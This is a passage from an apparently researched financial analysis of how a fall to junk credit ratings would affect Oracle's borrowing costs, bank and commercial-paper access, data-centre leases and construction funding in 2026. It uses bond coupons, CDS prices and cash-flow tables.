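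| Oracle, 2026 | $140 billion | -$23.7 billion (fiscal 2026) | High until at least fiscal 2028 | | |

These cases suggest that bond prices fall mostly before a downgrade and that a fallen angel can still borrow. But in three of the five falls, the second junk rating came within weeks of the first. Oracle has more room above junk at Moody's and Fitch than those three companies had, but Ford had even more at Moody's in 2005 and lost it within a summer. Oracle's bonds could therefore be removed from the indices soon after its first junk rating.

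The mild outcomes at Kraft Heinz and Warner Bros. Discovery are a poor guide for Oracle. Both had positive free cash flow, so they could choose when to borrow and use what they raised to replace old debt. S&P expects Oracle to run a deficit of nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027, almost twice what Ford raised in 2006 to pay for several years of restructuring.

Oracle would also find it harder to borrow against its assets. GMAC and Ford Credit owned car loans that they could pledge to lenders, and Ford owned its factories, but Oracle rents many of its data centres.

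Oracle has one advantage over the old carmakers. GM spent $5.3 billion on retiree health care and similar benefits in 2005, and it could not cut that bill without an agreement with its union. Much of Oracle's deficit comes from construction for new customers, and Oracle can refuse new contracts. But it would still have to pay rent on the data centres it has already leased and equip them for the customers it has already signed.

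## What a junk rating would add to Oracle's borrowing costs

Oracle paid almost 8% to borrow in November 2026, while all three agencies still rated it investment grade. Its borrowing costs had already risen so much that a junk rating would probably add little more than one percentage point, mainly on future debt. Oracle could afford that, but it might have more trouble finding enough lenders.

### What Oracle paid in November

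金融界 reported that Oracle offered six sets of notes on November 2, but Oracle sold only five, all with fixed coupons. *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the final terms.

**Oracle's notes of November 2, 2026**

| Maturity | Amount | Coupon | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2 billion | 7.000% | $140 million |
| 2031 | $1.75 billion | 7.450% | $130 million |
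| 2033 | $2.25 billion | 7.850% | $177 million |
| 2037 | $2.5 billion | 8.000% | $200 million |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 8.650% | $130 million |
| Total | $10 billion | 7.77% (average) | $777 million |

Oracle expected to receive about $10 billion after costs, so buyers must have paid close to face value. The coupons are therefore a good guide to the yields.

Oracle paid much less in its other recent bond sales. The next table compares the November coupons with those on similar maturities in three earlier sales. The coupons for the early 2025 sale come from Oracle's *Prospectus Supplement*, and those for the other two come from its *Annual Report* (2026).

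**Coupons on Oracle's fixed-rate notes, by approximate time to maturity**

| Maturity | Early 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.80% | | 4.55% | 7.00% |
| 5 years | | 4.45% | 4.95% | 7.45% |
| 7 years | 5.25% | 4.80% | 5.35% | 7.85% |
| 10 years | 5.50% | 5.20% | 5.70% | 8.00% |
| 20 years | | 5.875% | 6.55% | 8.65% |

At the February coupons, Oracle would have paid $539 million a year in interest on the $10 billion it borrowed through the five November notes. Borrowing nine months later added $238 million a year, an increase of 44%. The three-year notes it sold in November pay more than the 40-year notes it sold in February, which pay 6.85%.

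Part of the increase comes from higher US government borrowing costs rather than from Oracle itself. 董 reported in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！美国债市“挤爆了”，“集中度越来越高，最终都受AI周期影响* that the ten-year Treasury yield was back at 5.31% in early October. It was roughly 4.2% when Oracle sold its September 2025 notes. If Treasury yields changed little between early October and November 2, their rise accounts for about 1.1 points of the 2.8-point increase in Oracle's ten-year coupon. The other 1.7 points came from a wider spread, which grew from about 100 basis points to about 270.

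The two causes may be connected. Rich Privorotsky, a credit strategist at Goldman Sachs, told clients that AI companies were willing to borrow at high single-digit rates and that their demand for money was pushing up Treasury yields. If so, Oracle and its rivals are raising the base rate they all pay. A junk rating would affect only Oracle's spread over that rate.

### Comparisons with other borrowers

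In August, according to Ranganathan, Oracle's bonds yielded 7% to 8%, while Alphabet's and Amazon's yielded 2.5% to 3.5%. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Two months later the US government was paying more than 5% to borrow for ten years, so the low figures for Alphabet and Amazon may include bonds in euros or other currencies with lower interest rates. CDS prices mostly avoid this problem because they measure only credit risk. Insuring Oracle's debt cost 215 basis points in August, compared with about 80 for its peers.

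Oracle pays about as much to borrow as companies near the top of the junk market. Its ten-year bonds already yielded about as much as those of BB-rated companies in July, and its coupons have risen since. But its borrowing costs are still far below those at the bottom of that market, where Dubitsky thinks Oracle belongs. Spreads on CCC-rated bonds were approaching 1,000 basis points in October, according to 董, more than three times Oracle's ten-year spread in November.

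Oracle's spread was also still narrower than the roughly 360 basis points Kraft Heinz paid after it fell to junk in 2020, although the pandemic had widened spreads generally.

### The rise in the cost of insuring Oracle's debt

CDS prices show how the market's opinion of Oracle changed from day to day. The most widely quoted contract lasts five years. At 377 basis points, an investor pays $377,000 a year to insure $10 million of Oracle's debt.

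赵, in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, reported that Oracle's credit default swaps closed at a record 198.23 basis points about a week after S&P's July downgrade. The previous record, 198.18, was set on March 27, more than three months before the downgrade, so traders had seen the problem well before S&P acted on it.

The larger increase came later, without any further downgrade. The price reached 261 basis points on October 8 and about 300 on November 12. 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) put it at 356 on the morning of November 25, Beijing time, and Scott gives 377 for later that day. It then fell slightly before rising 21 basis points on December 4 to a record 384.87, according to Markit data cited in 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026).

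The December jump followed reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day, and its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. A month earlier, Oracle had sold notes also due in 2031 at 7.45%. If the December yield refers to the same notes, their price had dropped by about 4%. A new five-year bond would have cost Oracle about one percentage point more than in November, even though no agency had changed its rating.

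Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reported in mid-October that the cost of insuring US technology debt had reached a record. In late November, insuring SpaceX's debt cost 296 basis points, and insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing power, cost 1,314. Some of the rise in Oracle's CDS therefore reflects general worry about AI spending, which could ease or worsen regardless of what Oracle does.

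### What a CDS price implies about default

A CDS price can be turned into a rough probability of default. Take an investor who insures $100 of Oracle's debt at 377 basis points. The seller of the insurance receives $3.77 a year. Traders conventionally assume that bondholders recover 40% of face value after a default, so the seller would have to pay the other $60. The seller breaks even if the yearly probability of default times $60 equals $3.77:

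3.77 ÷ 60 = 6.3% a year

If that risk stays constant, the probability that Oracle defaults within five years is:

1 − e^(−0.0628 × 5) = 27%

The shortcut leaves out interest rates and the exact timing of payments, but its results are close to those of fuller models. For CoreWeave, it gives 67%, and Scott reports 68%.

**Default probabilities implied by Oracle's five-year CDS in 2026, assuming 40% recovery**

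| Date | CDS price in basis points | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | 198 | 3.3% | 15% |
| Early August | 215 | 3.6% | 16% |
| October 8 | 261 | 4.4% | 20% |
| November 12 | About 300 | 5.0% | 22% |
| November 25 | 377 | 6.3% | 27% |
| December 4 | 385 | 6.4% | 27% |

The implied default probability depends heavily on the assumed recovery. At a spread of 377 basis points, a recovery of 20% would imply a five-year default probability of 21%, and a recovery of 60% would imply 38%. Oracle's software business would still be worth a lot in a bankruptcy, which is a reason to expect a higher recovery. But creditors with claims on data centres and chips might be paid before ordinary bondholders.

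Even with the right recovery rate, 27% would be higher than the chance of default that sellers of insurance actually expect, because they want to earn more than their expected losses. They want a larger margin on a company like Oracle, which would be most likely to default during a general collapse of AI shares, when they would be losing money elsewhere too. If they believed that Oracle had a 10% chance of defaulting within five years, the break-even price would be about 126 basis points, and the other 251 would be their reward for taking the risk.

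Many buyers also push up the price of Oracle's CDS for reasons that have little to do with its own chance of default. Traders use the CDS to protect themselves against a general fall in AI shares, and banks that have lent to Oracle's projects may buy them to reduce their exposure. Historically, fewer than one in ten BB-rated companies have defaulted within five years, so if Oracle's chance of default were really 27%, it would be much riskier than a typical company just below investment grade. It probably isn't that risky, because it has $37 billion in cash and few repayments due early on.

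The same caution applies to claims that the CDS market "rates" Oracle as junk. Analysts infer such a rating from the credit ratings of other companies whose CDS prices are similar. According to Scott, the International Financing Review judged that the CDS prices of both Oracle and SpaceX implied a junk rating. SpaceX was profitable and had $93.5 billion in cash, so the implied rating may reflect unease about a whole industry as much as a company's ability to pay.

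### Bonds Oracle has already sold

A fall to junk would have little or no direct effect on most of Oracle's existing interest payments. Of the $43 billion of notes it sold in fiscal 2026, all but $500 million have fixed coupons, which average 5.62%.

Some companies' bonds contain a step-up clause, which raises the coupon after a downgrade to junk, often by 0.25 percentage points for each notch cut by each agency. Oracle's annual report lists a single coupon for each of its recent fixed-rate notes and mentions no such adjustment in its summary, so step-ups are probably not a major part of its debt. Oracle did warn investors that a rating change could raise interest on both outstanding and future debt, but the warning about outstanding debt may refer mainly to its bank loans.

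Oracle could bear the cost even if that reading were wrong. If all $127 billion of its index bonds had a standard step-up, a one-notch fall into junk at one agency would cost $318 million a year. A similar fall at a second agency would double that to $635 million, about a tenth of what Oracle now pays in interest.

Oracle benefits from the low fixed coupons on its debt. Its interest expense was $1.4 billion in the quarter to August 31, or $5.6 billion at an annual rate. Dividing that by its $129.5 billion of debt in May gives an average rate of about 4.3%. Scott's higher figure for total debt, $155.9 billion in August, probably includes leases and would give a lower rate. Even so, interest expense was 55% higher than a year earlier because Oracle had borrowed much more.

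### Refinancing and new bonds

A junk rating would raise Oracle's interest costs when it replaced old bonds. For example, $3 billion of its 4.55% notes mature in February 2029. Replacing them at 7%, the coupon on its three-year notes from November, would cost an extra $74 million a year. If a junk rating raised the new coupon to 8%, the extra cost would be $104 million a year. More than two thirds of that $104 million would come from the rates Oracle already faces as an investment-grade borrower.

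Refinancing would raise Oracle's total interest bill slowly. Only about $10 billion of its debt matures in fiscal 2028. Refinancing all of it at a rate one percentage point higher would add about $100 million a year, and any further increase would come only as later debt matured. A company that relied on short-term debt would be far more exposed to higher rates.

Oracle had promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money through fiscal 2030, and the November sales used up that limit. Refinancing does not count towards it, according to EconoTimes. If Oracle keeps the promise, any bonds it sells before June 2030 will only replace old ones, so a junk rating during that period would cost it nothing on additional bonds.

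The promise depends on Oracle's spending plans. *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Oracle expects capital expenditure to peak in this fiscal year and the next. S&P has admitted that it repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would need to spend, and Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, declined to say when free cash flow would turn positive. Estimates of the cost of a junk rating should therefore allow for the possibility that Oracle will have to borrow more than it intends.

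The studies of forced sales suggest roughly how much the rating itself might add to the yield on a new bond. A 1.3% drop in the price of a ten-year bond with an 8% coupon raises its yield by about 0.2 percentage points. An 8% drop, the widest gap in the 2009 study by Ellul and colleagues, raises it by about 1.25 points. Buyers of a new bond would want roughly the yield available on the old ones, so Oracle would pay extra yield in about that range if it had to borrow during the selling. In the 2009 study, the gap closed within about 14 weeks of the downgrade, so a company that could wait a few months would avoid most of the extra cost.

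### Bank loans and commercial paper

Oracle's main bank facility is a $10 billion revolving credit line, which lets it borrow, repay and borrow again up to that limit. Oracle signed the five-year agreement in March 2026 to replace a $6 billion one, and had not borrowed under it by May 31.

The interest rate on this loan depends on Oracle's credit rating. Agreements of this type contain a pricing grid, a table that sets two charges for each rating. The borrower pays a margin over a market interest rate on money it has drawn, and a smaller fee on the rest to compensate the banks for keeping it available. Both charges rise as the rating falls. The agreement also specifies which agencies' ratings count and what happens when they differ, so a cut by S&P alone might not move Oracle all the way to the junk row.

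For large companies near the junk line, one notch typically changes the margin by an eighth to a quarter of a percentage point. A quarter-point increase would cost Oracle $25 million a year if it had drawn the full $10 billion. If it had drawn nothing and the fee rose by 0.05 points, the added cost would be $5 million a year. Both amounts are negligible relative to Oracle's income.

Whether Oracle could still use the facility matters more. Banks cannot normally withdraw a committed credit line because of a downgrade alone. Ford drew $15.4 billion from its lines in March 2020, the month S&P cut it to junk. A bank can usually refuse to lend if the borrower has broken a covenant, such as a maximum debt ratio or a minimum ratio of earnings to interest. Oracle has plenty of room on interest, with EBITDA of $30.1 billion, or 5.4 times its annualised interest expense. If Oracle were rated junk when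 the facility expires in 2031, renewing it would be harder and might require collateral.

Commercial paper is more vulnerable. Oracle raised the limit of its programme to $10 billion in March 2026 and had $1.5 billion outstanding at the end of May. Buyers of commercial paper want almost no risk, so they rarely keep lending to a company whose credit is in doubt. Oracle's short-term rating is already A-3, the lowest for an investment-grade company. A cut in its long-term rating to BB+ would normally lower the short-term rating to B, which few buyers accept.

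Oracle warns in its risk disclosures that a downgrade could reduce its access to short-term funding. But losing its short-term funding programme would matter little if Oracle still had about $1.5 billion outstanding, because it could repay that from cash or its revolving credit. An extra percentage point of interest on that amount would cost $15 million a year.

However, the revolving credit appears to be a backup for the commercial paper programme, so the two should not be added together to make $20 billion of reserves. Companies usually keep a bank line to repay commercial paper when investors stop buying it, and Oracle set both at $10 billion in the same month. If Oracle had issued the full $10 billion of paper before a downgrade closed the market, repaying it could use up the entire bank line.

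### Whether markets have already charged for the fall

A common argument is that a junk rating would barely raise Oracle's borrowing costs because investors already treat its debt as junk. Oracle's yields and CDS prices support this as far as default risk goes. Anyone who bought its notes in November had read the same accounts as the agencies, and a lower rating from S&P would not make OpenAI any less likely to pay Oracle. The CDS price was also flat between March and July, which suggests that one downgrade had little effect once investors expected it.

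The July cut, however, did not take Oracle to junk. No index removed its bonds, and few funds had to sell them, so it is poor evidence about a downgrade that would lead to index removal and forced sales. GM's fall to junk in 2005 is more relevant. Traders had expected it for months, yet the price of GM's CDS still rose by about 75 basis points on the day. Some of that rise may have been because GM was cut two notches at once.

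The more likely investors think a fall to junk is, the less Oracle's spread should rise when it happens. Suppose a junk rating would add 100 basis points to the spread. If investors see an 80% chance of it, about 80 should already be in the price, leaving 20 to come. If they see a 25% chance, 75 would remain. Two junk ratings still look unlikely in the near future, so prices probably include only a small part of the cost of leaving the indices.

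Oracle's bond spread was probably narrower than its CDS price on December 4, which supports the same conclusion. Its 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% that day and five-year CDS cost 3.85% a year, a difference of 4.62 percentage points. The bond spread was narrower if a Treasury bond of the same maturity yielded more than 4.62%, as it probably did unless Treasury yields had fallen sharply since October.

Forced selling, or widespread fear of it, would tend to push Oracle's bond spread above its CDS price. The spread is below the CDS price, so bond investors do not seem to have priced in sales by index funds. The gap also suggests that hedging has raised the CDS price, making it overstate Oracle's borrowing costs.

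The argument is therefore about half right, because investors have priced in the condition of Oracle's business, which is the larger cost, but not much of the selling that would follow a second junk rating. They could also be wrong about the business. If the data centres open on time and OpenAI pays, Oracle's yields could fall even after a downgrade, as many fallen angels' yields have.

### The cost of one more percentage point

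A reasonable working assumption is that a junk rating would add one percentage point to the cost of new debt, which is towards the upper end of the range from the forced-sale studies. The table applies this to $10 billion, the size of the November bond sale, and to $50 billion, about the price of the Nvidia chips for one gigawatt of data centres, which 董 puts at $50 billion to $60 billion.

**Annual cost of one extra percentage point of interest**

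| New or refinanced debt | Extra interest | Compared with annualised interest expense of $5.6 billion | Compared with fiscal 2027 capital expenditure of $92.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | $500 million | 8.9% | 0.5% |

The capital expenditure figure is the midpoint of Oracle's forecast. In the quarter to August, Oracle spent $28.5 billion on construction and equipment, about 20 times its interest expense. A 1% rise in the price of chips and buildings would cost Oracle more in a year than an extra percentage point of interest on $50 billion of debt. But the extra interest would recur every year until the debt matured, adding up to $5 billion over ten years.

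Oracle could also cover $500 million in extra interest without much difficulty. It earned $17.1 billion in net income in fiscal 2026 and paid about $5.8 billion in dividends. Cutting the dividend by less than a tenth would be enough, although shareholders who have just accepted the sale of new stock would not welcome the cut.

Extra interest of $500 million a year would do little to push Oracle toward another downgrade, though some investors worry about a spiral in which downgrades and rising interest costs feed each other. EBITDA is measured before interest, so higher rates do not reduce it. If Oracle borrowed the full $500 million to pay the extra interest, its ratio of debt to EBITDA would rise by less than 0.02 in a year. S&P's other test, positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029, is a little more sensitive to interest costs, but $500 million is small compared with the $25 billion deficit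 S&P expects in fiscal 2028.

If interest rates overall stayed high, they would add more to Oracle's costs than a junk rating would. Borrowing $50 billion at 7.77% costs about $3.9 billion a year, compared with $2.8 billion at the fiscal 2026 average of 5.62%. The $1.1 billion difference is more than twice the assumed cost of a junk rating, and Oracle would pay it even if it kept investment grade. For this reason alone, contracts that Oracle priced in 2025, when borrowing cost less, may be less profitable than it expected.

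### Price or access

A high interest rate would therefore hurt Oracle less than being unable to borrow. S&P's forecasts imply a deficit of about $62 billion between September 2026 and May 2028, after subtracting the $5.4 billion that Oracle used in the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Oracle's August cash and the November financing total about $57 billion. The $10 billion revolving credit could cover the gap of about $5 billion, but Oracle would be left with almost no cash. This estimate also excludes dividends and maturing debt.

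If construction costs rose or customers paid late, Oracle would have to borrow perhaps tens of billions of dollars more. It sold $25 billion of bonds at once in February with an investment-grade rating, but a junk rating would leave it dependent on a much smaller market that had just taken in its old bonds. If every high-yield investor limited Oracle to 2% of their holdings, together they could own about $32 billion of its debt. The bonds leaving the investment-grade indices would have a face value of about $127 billion, almost four times as much. Many of those investors would reach their limit before Oracle offered any new bonds, and a higher coupon would not change the limit.

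The bond market was already crowded with data centre debt before Oracle's November sale. By early October, the largest data centre companies and related projects had sold at least $360 billion of bonds in 2026, or 5.8% of global bond sales, compared with 1.9% the year before. In about a week, SpaceX, Oracle and the chip maker Broadcom were seeking more than $150 billion of financing for themselves or their customers. Steven Kohlenstein, a portfolio manager at T. Rowe Price, warned that the risks were increasingly concentrated in a small group of companies that all depend on the same AI investment cycle. A fund manager who shares that concern might refuse more Oracle debt even at a generous yield, because the fund already owns bonds that would lose value if Oracle's did.

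Oracle seems to be aware of the problem. 董 cited a Wall Street Journal report in October that it was talking to the investment firm Apollo and to Goldman Sachs about a separate company that would buy chips with outside investors' money and lease them to Oracle. The aim was to keep Oracle from borrowing more itself and control the cost of its debt. Oracle also expects suppliers to give it credit and customers to provide hardware or pay in advance.

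These arrangements reduce Oracle's need for the bond market, but its credit rating still matters. An investor who buys chips to lease to Oracle relies on it to pay rent for years. If Oracle stopped paying, the investor would have less to recover than with a building, because chips lose value much faster. A supplier that lets Oracle pay later takes a similar risk for a shorter time. After a fall to junk, both might demand better terms or provide less financing.

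Oracle would find it hardest to borrow if the downgrade followed bad news about OpenAI. It might then need money because a customer had not paid, just as investors were trying to reduce their exposure to AI. If Oracle fell to junk in a calm market, with its customers paying and construction past its peak, it could probably refinance at about one percentage point more, and wait for better conditions if bond buyers demanded a higher rate.

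## Whether Oracle could keep building data centres

A fall to junk would not by itself stop Oracle's construction programme. By November 2026 Oracle had raised enough to pay for fiscal 2027, which ends in May 2027, if costs and customer payments are roughly as expected. Funding for fiscal 2028 looks tighter. Many of the buildings also depend on developers, who borrow against Oracle's promise to pay rent.

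### The money for fiscal 2027

Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion on construction and equipment, and it expects customers to repay $20 billion to $25 billion of that, according to TechChannel News' *Oracle plans up to $95b in fiscal 2027 capex*. The table uses the midpoint of each range.

Oracle has not published a forecast of its operating cash flow, but S&P's forecast of a $42 billion deficit implies one. If capital expenditure is $92.5 billion, operating cash flow must be about $50.5 billion, or $28 billion without the customers' repayments. The equivalent figure for fiscal 2026 was $27.4 billion, so S&P's forecast looks cautious for a company that expects its revenue to grow by a third.

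**Oracle's uses and sources of cash in fiscal 2027**

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $92.5 billion |
| Dividends, ordinary and preferred | $6.4 billion |
| Debt due within a year of May 31, 2026 | $7.2 billion |
| **Total uses** | **$106.1 billion** |
| Repayments by customers | $22.5 billion |
| Other operating cash flow | $28.0 billion |
| Shares sold between June and August | $20.0 billion |
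| Shares sold in November | $9.9 billion |
| Notes sold in November | $10.0 billion |
| **Total sources** | **$90.4 billion** |
| Shortfall to cover from reserves | $15.7 billion |
| Reserves at the start of the year | $31.9 billion |
| **Reserves left in May 2027** | **$16.2 billion** |

On these figures, Oracle needs no more financing for fiscal 2027. Without the November sales, it would have used up its reserves and still been almost $4 billion short.

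Fiscal 2028 would be harder to fund. S&P expects a deficit of about $25 billion, and dividends would take another $6.6 billion. Even if Oracle refinanced every bond that matured that year, it would be about $15 billion short by May 2028. This exceeds the $5 billion estimated earlier mainly because it includes dividends. The $10 billion revolving credit would cover two thirds of the shortfall.

### How customers' prepayments change free cash flow

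Some of Oracle's AI customers pay for their chips in advance, and others buy the chips themselves and send them to Oracle. The data centre gets the same equipment either way, but Oracle's reported cash flow depends on who pays and when.

**Effect of $1 billion of chips on Oracle's reported cash flow**

| Who provides the money | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
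| The customer pays Oracle in advance | +$1 billion | $1 billion | No change |
| The customer buys the chips | No change | None | No change |
| Oracle borrows | No change | $1 billion | -$1 billion |

Oracle's annual report (2026) partly supports Dubitsky's complaint that prepayments resemble loans. When a customer pays long before it receives the service, Oracle treats the contract as partly a financing arrangement and records interest expense on it. But it counts the cash as operating cash flow. These prepayments came to $4.6 billion in fiscal 2026, or 14% of operating cash flow.

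Prepayments have since grown quickly. Oracle's first-quarter results (2026) show operating cash flow of $23 billion for the three months to August, and Dubitsky estimates that nearly half of that, roughly $11 billion, was prepayments. Without them, the quarter's free cash flow would have been about -$16 billion instead of -$5.4 billion.

The reported figure is more useful for judging whether Oracle can keep building, because Oracle can buy chips with customers' cash just as it can with bondholders' money. But it may be a poor guide to the rest of fiscal 2027. If the $11 billion is part of the $20 billion to $25 billion that Oracle expects from customers this year, about half of that money has already arrived. S&P's forecast implies a deficit of almost $37 billion over the remaining three quarters.

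Oracle has some room for setbacks in that period, but not much. If customers repaid nothing more after August and the remaining $64 billion of construction and equipment cost 10% more than planned, Oracle would need about $18 billion more. That would use up the $16.2 billion of reserves and force it to draw on its credit line before the end of the year.

Newer contracts should need less of Oracle's money. The company signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts in the first quarter and said they did not change its plans to raise capital. Under the great majority of these contracts, customers will pay in advance or bring their own hardware, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of the company's call with analysts.

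### The October plan

On October 28, 2026, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion from the capital markets through fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt. The limit excludes refinancing and the $20 billion of shares Oracle sold over the summer. Dina (2026) reported in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* that Oracle plans to cover part of the remaining need with customers' prepayments, hardware that customers supply, and vendor financing, in which a supplier lets Oracle pay later.

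Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, said the $20 billion was the last Oracle needed for this round of investment, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). She forecast that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029, a year when analysts had expected it to be negative. Oracle's shares rose 10.7% that day.

Five days later Oracle used the whole allowance. It sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below its October 30 close, alongside $10 billion of notes, EconoTimes reported. The share price fell to a four-month low of $119.22 on the day of the sale, then rose about 6% the next morning (Moadel 2026, *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding*).

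Optimists think Oracle has now raised the money for its plans. Rob Oliver, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, said the sale "seems to be exactly what they previewed" and could not see why the market was alarmed. Oracle said in June that it would raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, and the summer and November sales add up to that.

Pessimists think Oracle has no allowance left for the next three and a half years, and Oracle has a poor record of keeping to its financing plans. In its February financing plan (2026), Oracle said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion in calendar 2026, but it had raised $70 billion by early November. In its June results (2026), it said it did not expect to issue more debt that year, but it sold the November notes less than five months later. It also spent $55.7 billion on construction and equipment in fiscal 2026 against a target of $50 billion, according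 to Outlook Business.

Which side is right depends mostly on fiscal 2028. If Oracle starts that year with $16.2 billion and pays its dividends, it can run a deficit of nearly $10 billion without raising new money. In July, S&P forecast a deficit of $25 billion. Oracle's own forecast implies a better result because it expects to bring in cash in the second half of the year, but the company has not said how large the first half's deficit will be. Its next results, due in December (Prior, 2026), will be the first test of the plan.

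Vendor financing could close part of the gap. In fiscal 2026 Oracle received a net $3.3 billion of short-term financing for its capital expenditure, which it reported separately from its operating cash flow. This financing has to be repaid, but it and new leases appear to fall outside the $20 billion limit. Oracle has therefore promised to limit only its sales of bonds and shares, and its total obligations can keep growing. It could also break that promise without defaulting on any debt, although investors would trust its next promise less.

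### Leases that outlast the customers

Oracle leases almost all of its roughly 181 data centre locations. Roughly $260 billion of its leases had not yet begun by mid-2026. Those leases run for 15 to 19 years, while its customer contracts last five years at most.

If every lease lasted 17 years and the first customer at each site stayed for five, customer contracts would cover about $76 billion of the rent. Oracle would owe the other $184 billion for years when it had no signed customer. S&P's Andrew Chang told Ranganathan that for Oracle to meet its lease payments, one has to assume AI demand several years from now will be at least as strong as it is today.

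Customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's AI chips in the quarter to August, and Oracle renewed or resold capacity at prices 20% above those in the earlier contracts, according to AlphaSense. These renewals are encouraging, but they came during a shortage. The contracts that matter most for the new leases will end in the early 2030s, when rivals may have far more capacity to rent out. Customers who renew then will probably want newer chips, so Oracle would have to spend heavily again to keep its data centres full.

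Oracle's customers may also be able to leave more easily than Oracle can. Dubitsky suspects that their contracts contain exits that Oracle's leases do not, but this is hard to check because Oracle does not publish the contracts.

The leases limit how much Oracle could save by building more slowly. Once a landlord hands over a finished building, Oracle owes rent even if it postpones buying chips and the building earns nothing. If the landlord finishes late, rent normally doesn't start until the building is ready. Reuters reported in a September headline, citing a source, that Oracle had triggered force majeure on one project because of power delays. A force majeure clause excuses a company from obligations it can't meet because of events beyond its control, and a lower credit rating would be very unlikely to qualify.

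### Developers' loans

The developer of a large campus typically sets up a separate company to own it, signs Oracle as the tenant, and borrows most of the construction cost. The lenders expect to be repaid from Oracle's rent, so they bear some of Oracle's credit risk even though the loan is not on Oracle's balance sheet. They care about its rating for much the same reason its bondholders do.

RD Michigan Property Owner, the company behind a campus in Michigan, has issued $14 billion of debt whose terms Ranganathan describes as explicitly linked to Oracle's rating. Such a link could mean that the interest rate rises after a downgrade, or that the agencies rate the project's debt by its tenant's credit, so that both fall to junk together. If the interest rate rose by one percentage point, the extra interest would cost $140 million a year, which would come out of the developer's profit unless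 the lease passed it on to Oracle. If the project's debt fell to junk with Oracle's, investors restricted to investment-grade debt could have to sell the Michigan bonds as well as Oracle's own.

An $18 billion loan for Jupiter, a data centre campus in New Mexico, has traded at about 90 cents on the dollar, according to Dubitsky. If the loan paid 7% and had five years left, a buyer at that price would earn about 9.6% a year. A lender considering a similar campus could buy the old loan instead, so the developer would have to offer a comparable return. Borrowing another $18 billion at 9.6% instead of 7% would cost the developer about $470 million more a year.

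That price matters more for future projects than for this one, whose developer already has its loan. Banks that cannot sell an old loan without a loss have less room to make a new one. All three agencies still rated Oracle investment grade at the time, so a downgrade to junk cannot explain the price. Lenders may worry about construction delays or about OpenAI, or may already have lent as much as they want to Oracle's projects.

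The reason for the best-known case of an investor withdrawing is disputed. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital had backed out of funding a $10 billion Oracle data centre meant for OpenAI because of concerns about Oracle's spending and rising debt. Blue Owl told Reuters that Oracle's debt had nothing to do with its decision. Blue Owl knows its own reasons best, but it would have little to gain from criticising Oracle's finances in public if it hopes to do more business with the company. The episode is weak evidence that Oracle has already lost a project because of its credit.

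### From a junk rating to slower construction

A junk rating would force Oracle to build less only if several other things happened first, and most of them are avoidable. The usual argument is that Oracle would have to build less because raising money would become harder and more expensive.

The most certain effect of a fall to junk is higher interest on new debt, but an extra percentage point on the $15 billion that Oracle might need in fiscal 2028 would cost only $150 million a year.

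A sudden demand for cash could do more harm. Oracle warns in its annual report that a downgrade could oblige it to post more collateral or provide letters of credit, which are bank guarantees that it will pay, but it gives no amounts. The leases that have not yet begun will cost about $15.3 billion a year on average. If, for example, landlords owed a quarter of that rent could demand a year's worth as security, Oracle would have to provide about $3.8 billion. It could probably do so, but guarantees often reduce how much a company can borrow under its credit line, which Oracle may need for other things.

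If a cut to junk delayed Oracle's data centres, it would most likely do so by making it harder for developers to finance them. Campuses that already have financing could go ahead, because lenders cannot normally take back their money just because the tenant's rating has fallen. Developers still seeking financing would have to offer lenders a higher return. Oracle could agree to pay more rent to cover this, or the project could wait. Oracle lists developers' failure to obtain financing as something that could delay its data centres, and it has little control over their lenders.

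A junk rating would not necessarily make customers and suppliers pull back. A customer that has paid in advance is in effect one of Oracle's creditors, so a junk rating would give it a reason to supply its own chips instead, which it would still own if Oracle got into financial trouble. That change would not slow construction. Chip makers want to keep selling to Oracle and might continue to offer it credit, though for shorter periods. However, Oracle warns that a downgrade could make it ineligible to contract with certain customers, which it doesn't name.

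Oracle would have to postpone its own purchases only if these sources fell short. It says it can adjust the timing of "certain discretionary capital expenditures", which leaves unclear how much of the programme it could delay. Spending on chips for a data centre that a customer is waiting for is presumably not discretionary.

### Oracle's choices if it ran short

If Oracle fell to junk and still needed money in fiscal 2028, it would have six main ways to find it or save it.

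| Choice | Effect on bondholders | Effect on shareholders | Effect on OpenAI's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-yield bonds | More debt with an equal claim | Higher interest costs | Arrives on time |
| Secured debt | New lenders have first claim on the pledged assets | Less interest than on unsecured junk debt | Arrives on time |
| More shares | Safer | Smaller stake in the company | Arrives on time |
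| Dividend cut | Safer | Less income | Arrives on time |
| More customer money | Safer at first, with less cash in later years | Same | Depends on whether OpenAI can pay |
| Delay | Less new debt, but also later revenue | Slower growth | Arrives late |

High-yield bonds would be the simplest choice but would break the October promise. A $15 billion sale would be large for a market that had just absorbed Oracle's existing bonds, so Oracle might have to split it into several smaller sales.

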